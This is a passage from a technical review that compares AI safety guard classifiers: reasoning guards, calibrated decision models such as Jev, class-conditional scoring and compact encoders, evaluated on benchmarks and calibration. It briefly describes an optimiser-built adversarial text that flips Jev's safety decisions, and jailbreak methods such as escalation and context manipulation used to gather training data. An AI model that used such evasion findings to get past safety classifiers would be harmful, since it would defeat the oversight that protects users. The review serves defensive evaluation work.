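The text-only study *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Majority voting over resampled arguments changed 5.08% of verdicts, and a linear probe on the guard's activations gave "harmful" a confidence of about 0.67 both early and late in the argument. The probe and the rising scores in *Reasoning's Razor* measure different things, so the results need not conflict. A probe can detect an early tendency towards a verdict, while the label itself becomes more predictable as the argument spells the verdict out. Some verdicts do depend on the argument, as the prompt that went from 9% to 99% shows.

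Sampling also takes a lot of compute. GuardReasoner-VL generated about 238 tokens per verdict and took 10.1 seconds on one GPU, compared with 0.068 seconds for ResponseGuard. Five arguments would take about 1,200 tokens, or 50 seconds if generated one after another. The GPU time per query is much lower on a server that handles many requests together. Liu and colleagues, using a faster GPU, report 36 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner and 14 milliseconds for a version without reasoning.

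### What reasoning adds

GuardReasoner's 8-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 84.1 on 13 benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for Llama Guard 3, which has the same base model. Training on the same examples without the reasoning gave 67.5. However, that baseline looks weak, because training without reasoning on just one of the four source datasets gave 78.9.

Na trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the GuardReasoner data with and without the reasoning traces. The average F1 was 81.35 with them and 81.42 without. The corresponding baseline in the GuardReasoner paper scored 74.7, so the way that baseline was trained probably explains much of the published gain.

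Reasoning seems to help more when the policy is unfamiliar. Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same safety dataset with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised F1 from 0.832 to 0.841 on standard safety benchmarks and from 0.845 to 0.878 on custom policies. Most of the gain on custom policies came from CoSA, a test whose policies can contradict ordinary safety rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game. One-sentence reasoning did as well as longer reasoning on the standard benchmarks but reached only 0.854 on custom policies.

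OpenAI trained its gpt-oss-safeguard models to reason from a written policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test with several policies in one prompt, where an answer counts as correct only if every policy's label is right.

| Model | Accuracy, several policies | F1, OpenAI moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
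| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Training on policies helped, since the safeguard models beat the gpt-oss models they came from by 11 to 14 points on the policy test. All six models can reason, so the table doesn't show how much reasoning contributed.

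A written argument also lets a reviewer check the model's reasoning against the policy. Liu and colleagues had three annotators relabel items that GuardReasoner had apparently got wrong, showing them its verdicts and explanations. After the corrections, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while Llama Guard 3's rose only from 68.5 to 69.4. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but the method favours GuardReasoner because the annotators reviewed only its apparent errors and saw its explanations. A written argument can also mislead a reviewer. OpenAI warns that its models' reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt.

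A system doesn't have to reason about every message. Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard to reason selectively, with a reward of 1.5 when more reasoning corrects a wrong verdict and a penalty of 1.25 when it makes a correct verdict wrong. Sreedhar and colleagues trained one model to classify with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, it had an F1 of 0.847 on the standard benchmarks, compared with 0.832 for the model trained only on labels. On custom policies, it scored 0.855 without reasoning and 0.868 with it. After checking the model's recall without reasoning at the required FPR, an operator could score all traffic that way and generate reasoning only for unusual policies or for cases that go to a reviewer.

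## Language models that return a probability for every label

An operator who needs a usable score but no written argument can use a decision model, which is a language model adapted to return a probability for every permitted label instead of text. It reads the policy, the message and the labels once and returns, say, 0.82 for "unsafe" and 0.18 for "safe". Interest in such models grew quickly in September 2026, when TypeSafe AI released a commercial one called Jev. Much of the research since then has been about whether a decision model offers anything that the token scores of an ordinary language model don't.

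### Four ways to get the scores

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged and computes token scores from the logits of letters that stand for the options.

Developers can also train the model on labelled decisions and then read the same logits. Most who do this use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to the network's layers.

A third method replaces the vocabulary layer. This layer multiplies the network's final hidden state h (a long list of numbers) by a matrix with one row per token, which gives one logit per token. A classification head has one row per label instead. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, start from the vocabulary layer's rows for the letters A to P, W₀, and learn a correction:

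z = W₀h + D × std(h) + b

Here std(h) is a standardised version of h. D and b start at zero, so the untrained head gives exactly the letter scores. LoRA produced most of the improvement in their tests, and training the head alone produced little or none.

Other evidence suggests that the head matters little. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), an audit of early research on Jev and similar models, describes an experiment by Yu and Yao that kept the underlying model, data and training budget the same. Average accuracy was 76.1% whether the model used a dedicated head or the ordinary vocabulary layer. A head with fixed slots, trained on at most four options, did much worse when it had to choose among eight.

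The fourth method is to train the model with a reward for calibrated probabilities. It can be combined with any of the other three because it changes what the model learns, not where the software reads the score.

### Why a reward can favour honest probabilities

Suppose a message has a probability p of being harmful, as far as anyone can tell from its text, and the model gives "unsafe" a probability of q. If the reward is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, and training samples the label from the model's own probabilities, the expected reward is

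pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

This is a straight line in q that rises all the way to q = 1 whenever p is above 0.5, so training pushes the model towards certainty even if p is only 0.51. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* attributes the overconfidence of reasoning models to this kind of reward, which gives the same credit to a lucky guess as to a well-founded answer.

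A proper scoring rule is a reward whose expected value is highest when the model reports its actual probability. The negative of the Brier score is one. Its expected value is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. The table shows the expected rewards when p is 0.7. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the true label.

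| Reported q | Correctness reward | Negative Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | −0.30 | −∞ |

The log score is also the negative of cross-entropy, the usual loss in supervised training. Training on labelled examples therefore rewards calibrated probabilities even without reinforcement learning. This fits the results of Yaldiz and colleagues, whose supervised model was much better calibrated than the one rewarded only for correct verdicts. Whether the log score is used in supervised training or reinforcement learning, the incentive applies only to the training data, so it doesn't guarantee calibration on a new task or on data with a different share of harmful messages.

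### Jev

TypeSafe AI opened Jev to early access in mid-September 2026. A developer sends Jev a "state", which can be text or structured data, and one or more questions about that state. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question, and Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows how Jev answered questions of all three types about a customer whose payouts kept failing.

| Type | What it asks | Example | Jev's answer |
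|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which option on a list applies? | Which of four teams should handle this? | Billing, 0.97 |
| Score | Which level on an ordered scale applies? | How frustrated is the customer? | Frustrated, 0.66; expected level 2.34 |
| Noul | Is a statement true? | Is the customer asking for a refund? | 0.07 |

The four frustration levels ran from "Calm" to "Angry". If they are numbered 0 to 3, an expected level of 2.34 means that nearly all the remaining probability was on "Angry". A moderation system could ask one Noul question per harm category, since Jev evaluates each question separately.

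A question to Jev can have up to 255 options. For long lists, the company describes a two-stage procedure that first scores the options independently and then chooses among them. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free.

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), calls the training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions and mentions a new architecture and a "parallel sampler". TypeSafe has not published the architecture, training data, reward or weights, so outsiders can't tell whether the reward is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. In *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, Hume (2026) inferred from 10,000 API calls that Jev is built on a pretrained left-to-right language model. TypeSafe says that Jev is not a language model.

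### What independent studies found

Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers posted between 19 and 24 September 2026, 22 of which tested Jev. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one version of the model in its first nine days, and many of the papers are weak. Of the 27 that evaluated a model, 12 gave no confidence interval or significance test for their main results.

Most studies measured median response times of 0.15 to 0.45 seconds for these models, and several found that they cost tens to hundreds of times less than a leading language model.

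Jev was less accurate than the strongest language models on tests hard enough to show differences between models. It trailed by a median of 11.6 macro F1 points on social-science labelling, 5.8 accuracy points on contract analysis, and 14.6 points on JudgeBench, where models judge which of two answers is better. Reports that Jev matched other models mostly came from tests on which almost every strong model scored close to 100%.

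It's also unclear how much of Jev's performance comes from its design. Only five of the 27 papers clearly included a baseline that read label probabilities from an ordinary language model. Most of the others that made comparisons had the language models write out an answer. In one of the five, Ren and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect scam calls. It had an AUROC of 0.972 when trained as a decision model, and 0.950 when trained to generate its answer, with the score read from the label token. After temperature scaling, both versions had an ECE of 0.050.

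### Ordinary language models as decision models

*LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) numbers the options, begins the model's reply with "Best answer: [", and computes the probability of each possible ending, such as "1]" or "12]". The closing bracket distinguishes option 1 from options such as 12 that start with the same digit, and the method works for any number of options. The table gives results on the 231 public questions of JevBench, a benchmark for decision models, and accuracy on Banking77, which has 77 labels.

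| Model and method | JevBench accuracy | JevBench ECE | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B, unchanged, numbers | 81.4% | 0.057 | 69.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, unchanged, letters | 80.5% | 0.061 | – |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, LoRA, numbers | 84.0% | 0.050 | 75.4% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, unchanged, numbers | 56.7% | 0.278 | 22.2% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, LoRA, numbers | 61.0% | 0.121 | 59.0% |

The 2.6-point gain from training the larger model amounts to only six of the 231 questions. The smaller model gained far more, especially on Banking77. When Li and Wagle trained the 4-billion-parameter model only on data about users' intents, its Banking77 accuracy rose by 7.7 points, but its JevBench accuracy fell by 6.5 points and its ECE rose to 0.134. Their later runs used more varied data, and the loss in every run penalised changes to the model's other predictions.

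Geuter and colleagues compared open models with Jev on OpenDecisions, their own set of 2,352 questions. They scored each system by averaging an accuracy measure and a calibration measure. Gemma 4 31B, unchanged except for temperature scaling, scored 79.6, and Jev scored 80.1. After training on 261,561 decisions, Gemma scored 89.0.

The first result is more convincing than the second. Qwen 3.8 27B was one of three models that checked the answers to about three quarters of the test questions, and also supplied target probabilities for most of the training data. The code that wrote the remaining test questions also wrote some of the training questions. Part of the nine-point lead may therefore reflect training for this particular test. On seven public datasets, their models were only about as accurate and well calibrated as Jev.

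The serving code is also worth checking before setting thresholds on these models, because it moves any yes/no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. Messages with scores of 0.25 and 0.45 therefore both get 0.199, and no threshold can separate them.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, tried to reduce the bias towards certain positions in the list of options. Their software extends the label-swap averaging described earlier to longer lists by asking the question once for each rotation of the list. Across eleven models choosing among 20 banking intents, reversing the list changed 32.8% of answers before the correction and 13.8% after it, while average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.7%. With two options, the share of answers changed fell from 18.0% to zero, as the method guarantees, because both orders produce the same two prompts.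 Stopping early when one option was far ahead roughly halved the number of runs in two of four tests.

The AnyJev team also found a fault that accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed. With gpt-oss, the prompt stopped one marker too early and the feasible mass on the letters was 0.000, but the software still returned plausible answers.

### Why studies disagree about calibration

In an announcement, Almeida describes Jev's probabilities as calibrated. The evidence for this is mixed, partly because the studies measured different things. The table includes three papers that Tang and Zheng reviewed: Ibrahim and Zaki, Ruoqi Guo and colleagues, and Rafe and Das on police crash reports. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) is a company's own test.

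| Study | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and Zaki | 18 social-science tasks | Stated confidence of 19 language models | Jev better than most, worse than the best three |
| Geuter and colleagues | OpenDecisions | Letter scores of open models | Open models better |
| Islam | Banking77, 77 labels | – | Answers scored 0.6–0.7 were right 44% of the time |
| Ruoqi Guo and colleagues | Failures of AI alignment | – | ECE 0.047 pooled; median of 0.168 per benchmark |
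| Rafe and Das | Facts in crash reports | – | Scores too moderate, and too high on average |

The choice of comparison explains much of the disagreement. Jev did well against stated confidence, which TypeSafe's own comparison software also prompts language models to give, but less well against token scores. Ibrahim and Zaki found that fitting a single temperature was enough for some cheap language models to outperform Jev. In Cook and Song's tests, a plain token score ranked right verdicts above wrong ones about as well as Jev did.

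Pooling datasets can also hide calibration errors. Suppose a model gives every message a score of 0.3, and one dataset is 10% harmful while another of the same size is 50% harmful. The combined share is 30%, so the scores look perfectly calibrated, but they are off by 0.2 on each dataset. This is why Ruoqi Guo and colleagues' two figures differ.

The direction of the error also depends on the task. Islam's results show overconfidence, and a temperature fitted on 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third. The crash study shows underconfidence, with logits that had to be multiplied by 1.63, the calibration slope, to fit the human labels. Applying the correction from one task to the other would have made calibration worse. Calibration also depends on the type of question. In a simulation of how populations respond to surveys and choices, asking one Noul question per option and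 rescaling the answers gave much better calibration than asking a single Choice question.

*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates some of these effects. It sends the same requests to eight decision models, including Jev, and to four open language models, and scores trained classifiers on the same items. For the larger language models, it records both the probabilities each model gives in its answer and the likelihood of each option, so a difference between the two can't come from the model or the data. None of the 17 closest earlier evaluations had fully compared several hosted and open decision models and also tested a classifier trained on the same items.

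On current evidence, Jev's scores need the same check on labelled data as any other classifier's. Jev has not been shown to be better calibrated than token scores with a fitted temperature.

### What a closed list of options leaves unsolved

A decision model can't return an invalid output, because it writes no text. TypeSafe advertises this as being unable to hallucinate, but a permitted label can still be wrong. A message that fits none of the labels also still gets a probability for every one of them, as it does under a mask.

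The names of the options can override their definitions. Suppose "yes" means that a message breaks the policy and "no" means that it doesn't. If the developer swaps the names but keeps the definitions, the verdicts should stay the same. When Sun and colleagues made such a swap, Jev's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581. The verdict flipped 76.9% of the time for one open decision model and 19.5% for another, which averages its representation of the option's name and definition before scoring. Neutral names such as "option 1" are simple to test.

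Confident errors also remain. Tang and Zheng report that Jev's mean confidence was 0.778 when it chose the wrong software tool on one benchmark. Xu showed that an attacker can cause such errors by using an optimiser to search for text that would change Jev's decision without changing the right answer. Adding this text made 61.4% of initially correct decisions wrong. In 45% of all initially correct decisions, Jev gave the wrong option a probability of at least 0.7. Adding neutral text made only 2.2% wrong.

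Jev also rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and none of the 2.4 million answers in the crash study was below 0.01. If a category of harm applies to one message in 500, even the lowest score, 0.01, is five times that rate.

### Scoring the text under each label

All the methods so far ask how probable each label is, given the text. Class-conditional scoring asks how probable the text is, given each label:

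s = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

Let π be the share of texts that are unsafe. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the text is unsafe are s + ln(π / (1 − π)). If the two labels are equally common, the second term is zero and the score is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, used this approach to build LLaDA-Guard, an 8-billion-parameter guard model. Its base, LLaDA, is a masked diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The software hides about 15% of the message's tokens and records their log-probability, first with "unsafe" in the input and then with "safe". Suppose it hides 3 tokens of a 20-token message, and their total log-probability is −6.0 under "unsafe" and −6.6 under "safe". Scaling the difference up to the whole message gives s = 0.6 × 20/3 = 4, or a score of 0.98. If only 1% of messages are harmful,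 the log-odds are 4 − 4.6 = −0.6, and the probability is 0.36.

LLaDA-Guard averages over three random sets of hidden tokens for each label. Lek and colleagues trained it on 40,000 examples with a cross-entropy loss on the final score and a second loss that rewards the model for predicting the text well under the correct label.

In the table, F1 is an average over six public datasets. The other columns also cover a seventh dataset, which contains only harmless prompts that look dangerous. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln(probability given to the true label), so it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

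| Guard model | F1 | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.91 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.326 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.83 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.479 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 83.23 | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.502 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.75 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.483 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 82.33 | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.353 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.05 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.474 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.80 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.687 |

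LLaDA-Guard's F1 is only negligibly higher than WildGuard's, and Qwen3Guard ranked messages slightly better than LLaDA-Guard did. The calibration results are stronger, since LLaDA-Guard had the best average on all three measures against twelve other guards. However, these scores are uncorrected, and fitting a temperature might close much of the gap. Qwen3Guard also ran in strict mode, which is a poor fit for ToxicChat. Its loose-mode F1 on that dataset, given earlier, is higher than LLaDA-Guard's 77.6.

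To isolate the effect of the method, Lek and colleagues made the same trained model predict the label directly. Average F1 on five datasets fell from 83.3 to 79.2, with most of the loss on chatbot responses. The difference probably overstates the method's benefit, because the model was trained to reconstruct messages, not to predict labels.

The clearest advantage is in judging a response separately from its prompt, which Llama Guard 3 failed to do in the blank-response test described earlier. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe responses with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. The share of responses judged unsafe rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 21 for Llama Guard 3, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. The share barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for prompts and responses, so simpler methods can provide the same benefit.

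LLaDA-Guard needs six reconstructions per message, whereas an ordinary guard can produce its label token in one pass. Lek and colleagues tested it only in English and only with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", so it is unclear whether the method would work with a policy the operator writes into the prompt.

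## Encoder and generative classifiers on safety and moderation tasks

Encoder classifiers also return a probability for every label without generating text. The ones used for moderation often have well under a billion parameters, while LLaDA-Guard has 8 billion. In controlled tests on ordinary text, encoders classify better than generative models of the same size. Moderation studies usually compare a small encoder with a much larger language model, and their results depend heavily on the training data, the test set and the threshold.

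### Controlled comparisons on ordinary text

Two published models usually differ in size, training data and training method as well as architecture. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed most of these differences by training Ettin, a set of matched model pairs with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair has an encoder, which learned to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, and a decoder, which learned to predict the next token. Both were trained on the same data with nearly the same recipe.

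On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2 and the 400-million-parameter decoder scored 88.2. Training decoders on another 50 billion tokens, with the task of filling in hidden ones, did not close the gap. Decoders were better at most generative tasks.

The largest Ettin models have 1 billion parameters, whereas many generative guard models have 7 to 27 billion. An encoder's advantage over a decoder two or three times its size is weak evidence of how it would do against one fifty times its size. Weller and colleagues expect that a 3-billion-parameter encoder would beat the decoders of 7 billion or more that lead text-embedding rankings, but they didn't train that encoder.

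The amount of training data also matters. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained small models from scratch on nine classification datasets, using between 128 examples and the full set. They count a model as generative if it learns to predict the text as well as the label, so the term covers several designs:

- The label-last model reads the text and then predicts the label, as Llama Guard does.
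- The label-first model scores the text under each label, like the class-conditional scoring in the previous section.
- The masked model fills in a blank where the label belongs.
- The diffusion model learns to restore masked text and also predicts a masked label.

With 12 layers and few examples, the label-first and diffusion models beat the encoder. In that setting, the label-last model generally did worse than the label-first model, and its results varied more between runs. So the advantage with little data doesn't clearly extend to classifiers that write a label after reading the text. With full datasets, the masked model did best. With only one layer, the encoder was the only design that kept improving as the data grew.

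Kasa and colleagues also randomly dropped or replaced tokens in the test texts. The table gives the share of tokens they could change before a 12-layer model's F1 fell by 10%.

| Design | Tokens dropped | Tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Label last | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Label first | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Masked | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |

The encoder was well calibrated at every training-set size on SST-5, the film-review dataset. The masked model matched it only with plenty of training data. With little data, the 12-layer label-first model was better calibrated than the label-last model on seven of the nine datasets. Larger models were calibrated no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse.

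None of these models was pretrained, so the results show how the designs learn but can't be used to predict how an 8-billion-parameter guard model would compare with a pretrained encoder.

### Trained encoders and prompted language models

Practitioners often choose between training an encoder on labelled examples and prompting a large language model. Bucher and Martini's *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) compared the two approaches on four text-classification tasks. Small BERT-style encoders fine-tuned on a moderate amount of data beat GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus on all four when the language models were prompted without worked examples.

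Generative models have since overtaken encoders on at least one safety test. In the study described next, a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 of 0.767, while an encoder trained on more than half a million examples had 0.547. But even GPT-4o mini, which dates from July 2024, had 0.706, so better language models are only part of the explanation. The encoder also had to classify material from benchmarks that weren't in its training data, which is harder than classifying new examples from a familiar source.

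No study cited here uses the best models of 2026 to repeat Bucher and Martini's comparison, so the size of the gap on familiar tasks is unknown for those models.

### Ettin against Llama Guard and prompted judges

Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, trained two Ettin encoders to recognise harmful chatbot responses. They sent 9,968 prompts from 14 datasets to 16 chatbots, using single-turn prompting, decomposition, escalation and context manipulation. This produced 563,216 prompt-response pairs. Seven judges (Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and five prompted language models) labelled each pair, and the majority vote became the training label.

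The test set, or holdout, uses 1,400 prompts from two other benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate. Running them through four newer models with the same four methods produced 42,899 usable pairs. The table's false positive rates are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Classifier | F1 | Precision | Recall | Share flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.767 | 0.743 | 0.792 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
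| SorryBench judge (GPT-4o mini) | 0.706 | 0.585 | 0.888 | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| JailbreakBench judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.615 | 0.781 | 0.507 | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Ettin 150M | 0.547 | 0.519 | 0.578 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Ettin 400M | 0.449 | 0.304 | 0.854 | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.385 | 0.440 | 0.342 | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| Claude judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.319 | 0.190 | 0.994 | 25.1% | 21.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.309 | 0.236 | 0.447 | 9.1% | 7.3% |
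| StrongReject judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.289 | 0.172 | 0.900 | 25.1% | 21.8% |

The encoder Ettin 150M caught 58% of harmful items, while Llama Guard 4 caught 34%. This is the clearest result for encoders because the two models have similar false positive rates. Three prompted judges had higher F1 scores than either encoder. Two of them follow the official protocols of the benchmarks that make up the holdout, which may have helped them.

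The larger encoder has a lower F1 but ranks items nearly as well as the smaller one, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.939. The main difference is the threshold, which Jeon and colleagues chose for each model on validation data. On the holdout, the 400M model's threshold flagged nearly three times as many items.

The paper also describes the encoders as having "more stable calibration behavior". Its evidence is the share of items each classifier flagged, such as 4.8% for Ettin 150M and 25.1% for the Claude judge. That share doesn't measure calibration, and the paper reports no ECE. A classifier can flag the right number of items and still choose many of the wrong ones. About half of Ettin 150M's flags were false alarms.

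### What the holdout labels describe

The test has a more basic problem. Jeon and colleagues state that the holdout labels come from the original benchmarks and describe the prompts, but the classifiers are supposed to judge the responses. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the prompt is harmful but the response is safe, so a classifier that correctly labeled the response safe would be marked wrong.

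The published numbers don't fit that description, however. The share of positive items equals precision times the share flagged, divided by recall. For the AILuminate judge, this gives 0.743 × 5.1% / 0.792, or 4.8%, and most other rows agree, though Ettin 150M's figures give 4.3%. AILuminate supplies 1,200 of the 1,400 prompts, and its prompts are written to elicit hazardous responses, so prompt-level labels should make most of the holdout positive. A share of 4.8% is closer to the share expected if the labels recorded which responses from well-defended chatbots were harmful.

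The description may be wrong and the labels suitable. Until this is resolved, the ranking in the table is weak evidence of how any particular pair of classifiers compares.

### Disagreement in the training labels

The seven judges often disagreed about the training data. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when all judges agree, was 0.23. Agreement between the Claude and StrongReject judges was almost at chance level (0.03). Both used Claude Haiku 4.5, but with different instructions and criteria for harm.

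Jeon and colleagues then kept only the items that either no judge or at least five judges had flagged. This left 307,000 training pairs and raised kappa to 0.81. Both encoders had much higher F1 scores on a subset of the holdout chosen for similar agreement. Jeon and colleagues conclude that noisy labels limit the encoders' performance more than architecture does.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the subset alone, since removing the items that judges disagree about makes a test easier for almost any classifier. A comparison between encoders trained on filtered and unfiltered labels is more informative:

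| Encoder and training labels | F1 | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin 150M, unfiltered | 0.800 | 0.956 | 0.688 | 0.988 |
| Ettin 150M, filtered | 0.853 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.978 |
| Ettin 400M, unfiltered | 0.851 | 0.984 | 0.750 | 0.993 |
| Ettin 400M, filtered | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.896 | 0.984 |

Filtering raised F1 but slightly lowered AUROC. The encoders trained on filtered labels flagged more items, which raised recall and lowered precision, but they ranked the items no better. A different threshold might have given the encoders trained on unfiltered labels the same gain in F1.

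Another way to handle disagreement is to keep it in the training data. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained two Polish encoders, with 124 million and 443 million parameters, on 6,885 texts. More than 1,500 volunteers rated the texts, and each text received seven or eight ratings. If 66% of a text's raters considered it hateful, the training target was 0.66 instead of 1. The model's score therefore estimates the share of people who would object to a text.

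This makes the choice of threshold more important. In the evaluation, a text counts as harmful if at least 60% of annotators said so, but the classifier flags it at a score of 0.5. A text that 55% of annotators consider harmful would therefore produce a false alarm even if the classifier correctly gave it a score of 0.55.

These encoders were trained on only 2,295 texts. On 4,590 others, the smaller encoder had an F1 of 0.775 over all category decisions, and the larger had 0.791. Changes to spelling, capitals, spacing and Polish accents reduced the smaller encoder's F1 to 0.638 and the larger's to 0.694.

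### A compact encoder and guard models of 7 to 27 billion parameters

The input to GLiGuard, the 0.3-billion-parameter encoder from the first section, starts with a marker and the name of a task, such as "response safety". The permitted labels follow, each with its own marker in front, then any further tasks, and finally the message. Because the encoder reads in both directions, the vector it computes at a label's marker reflects the message and the competing labels. The small output network turns that vector into the label's logit.

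During training, Zaratiana and colleagues shuffled the labels, dropped each one with 15% probability, and dropped whole tasks with 5% probability. This should make the encoder less sensitive to the order and number of labels.

The next table gives average F1 on five sets of prompts and four sets of responses. The third column leaves out two of the prompt sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, because they contain only harmful prompts and a guard can do very well on them by flagging everything. The last column leaves out SafeRLHF, where GLiGuard had an unusually large lead of 14 points.

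| Guard model | Prompts | Prompts, three sets | Responses | Responses, three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 89.4 | 82.8 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.7 | 81.3 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 88.0 | 80.6 | 82.4 | 88.5 |
| GLiGuard 0.3B | 87.7 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 84.6 | 83.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 82.5 | 72.4 | 70.8 | 80.3 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 69.6 | 68.8 | 66.5 | 71.2 |

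GLiGuard's closest counterpart is WildGuard, a generative guard trained on the same dataset. The two perform nearly equally on prompts, although WildGuard is more than twenty times as large. On responses, GLiGuard's average depends on its SafeRLHF score, and when that benchmark is excluded, its average is about six points below WildGuard's. Most of this gap comes from XSTest, which contains harmless requests that look dangerous. GLiGuard scored 74.3 on XSTest and WildGuard scored 94.7.

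Zaratiana and colleagues also chose GLiGuard's decision rule after comparing results on these same benchmarks. The rule flags a message if either the safety task or the harm-category task finds a problem. The prompt average was 87.7 with this rule and 87.0 with the safety task alone. All of that gain came from the two sets of harmful prompts, and F1 on OpenAI's moderation data fell by four points.

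A review of the errors found that GLiGuard reacts too strongly to certain words, flagging "Like a gun?" and a remark about needing to punish bad people. It also missed harmful requests wrapped in long fictional stories. Some apparent errors were probably mistakes in the benchmarks. One benchmark labels a request for a hit man as safe, and another labels a question about how to "wipe out the competition" as unsafe.

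### New policies and unfamiliar harms

GLiGuard can evaluate any selection of its trained tasks, but its paper leaves testing on other policies for future work. Experiments on GLiNER Guard, a separate family of encoders, suggest that putting labels in the input doesn't guarantee that an encoder can use new ones. The GLiNER Guard models also detect personal data such as names and addresses. Minko and colleagues trained two compact versions with about 146 million parameters and a 209-million-parameter version called Omni.

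On Banking77, which has 77 labels, the compact versions were right 8% and 1% of the time without further training, while random guessing would be right 1.3% of the time. Omni reached 59% and GPT-4o reached 78%. GLiNER2, the general-purpose encoder that Minko and colleagues adapted to make Omni, reached 70%, so safety training removed some of the model's ability to handle new labels.

A prompted language model has a clear advantage when an operator writes a new rule and has no examples. Specialised generative guards may have a much smaller advantage, because those in the compliance tests described earlier did not apply the rule they were given.

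Even when a policy is familiar, a classifier can also miss harms that its training data didn't cover. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of financial, medical and legal requests in which technical terms conceal the harm, such as a question about how to hide "haircuts" (risk-based reductions in the value of an asset). The table gives F1 on the test's prompts.

| Moderation tool | F1 |
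|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.3 |
| Detoxify | 0.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.5 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 14.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 17.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.4 |
| ExpGuard 7B | 93.3 |

These results don't show that generative guards are better than conventional classifiers, since ShieldGemma, with its narrow policy, is also generative. A tool built to detect insults and threats isn't designed to flag a polite question about accounting. When Choi and colleagues removed the specialised examples from ExpGuard's training data, its F1 fell from 93.3 to 85.3, about the same as WildGuard's. The test prompts also came from the same process as ExpGuard's training prompts. Comparing architectures properly would require training an encoder on the same specialised examples, which the study didn't do.

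### Long texts and conversations

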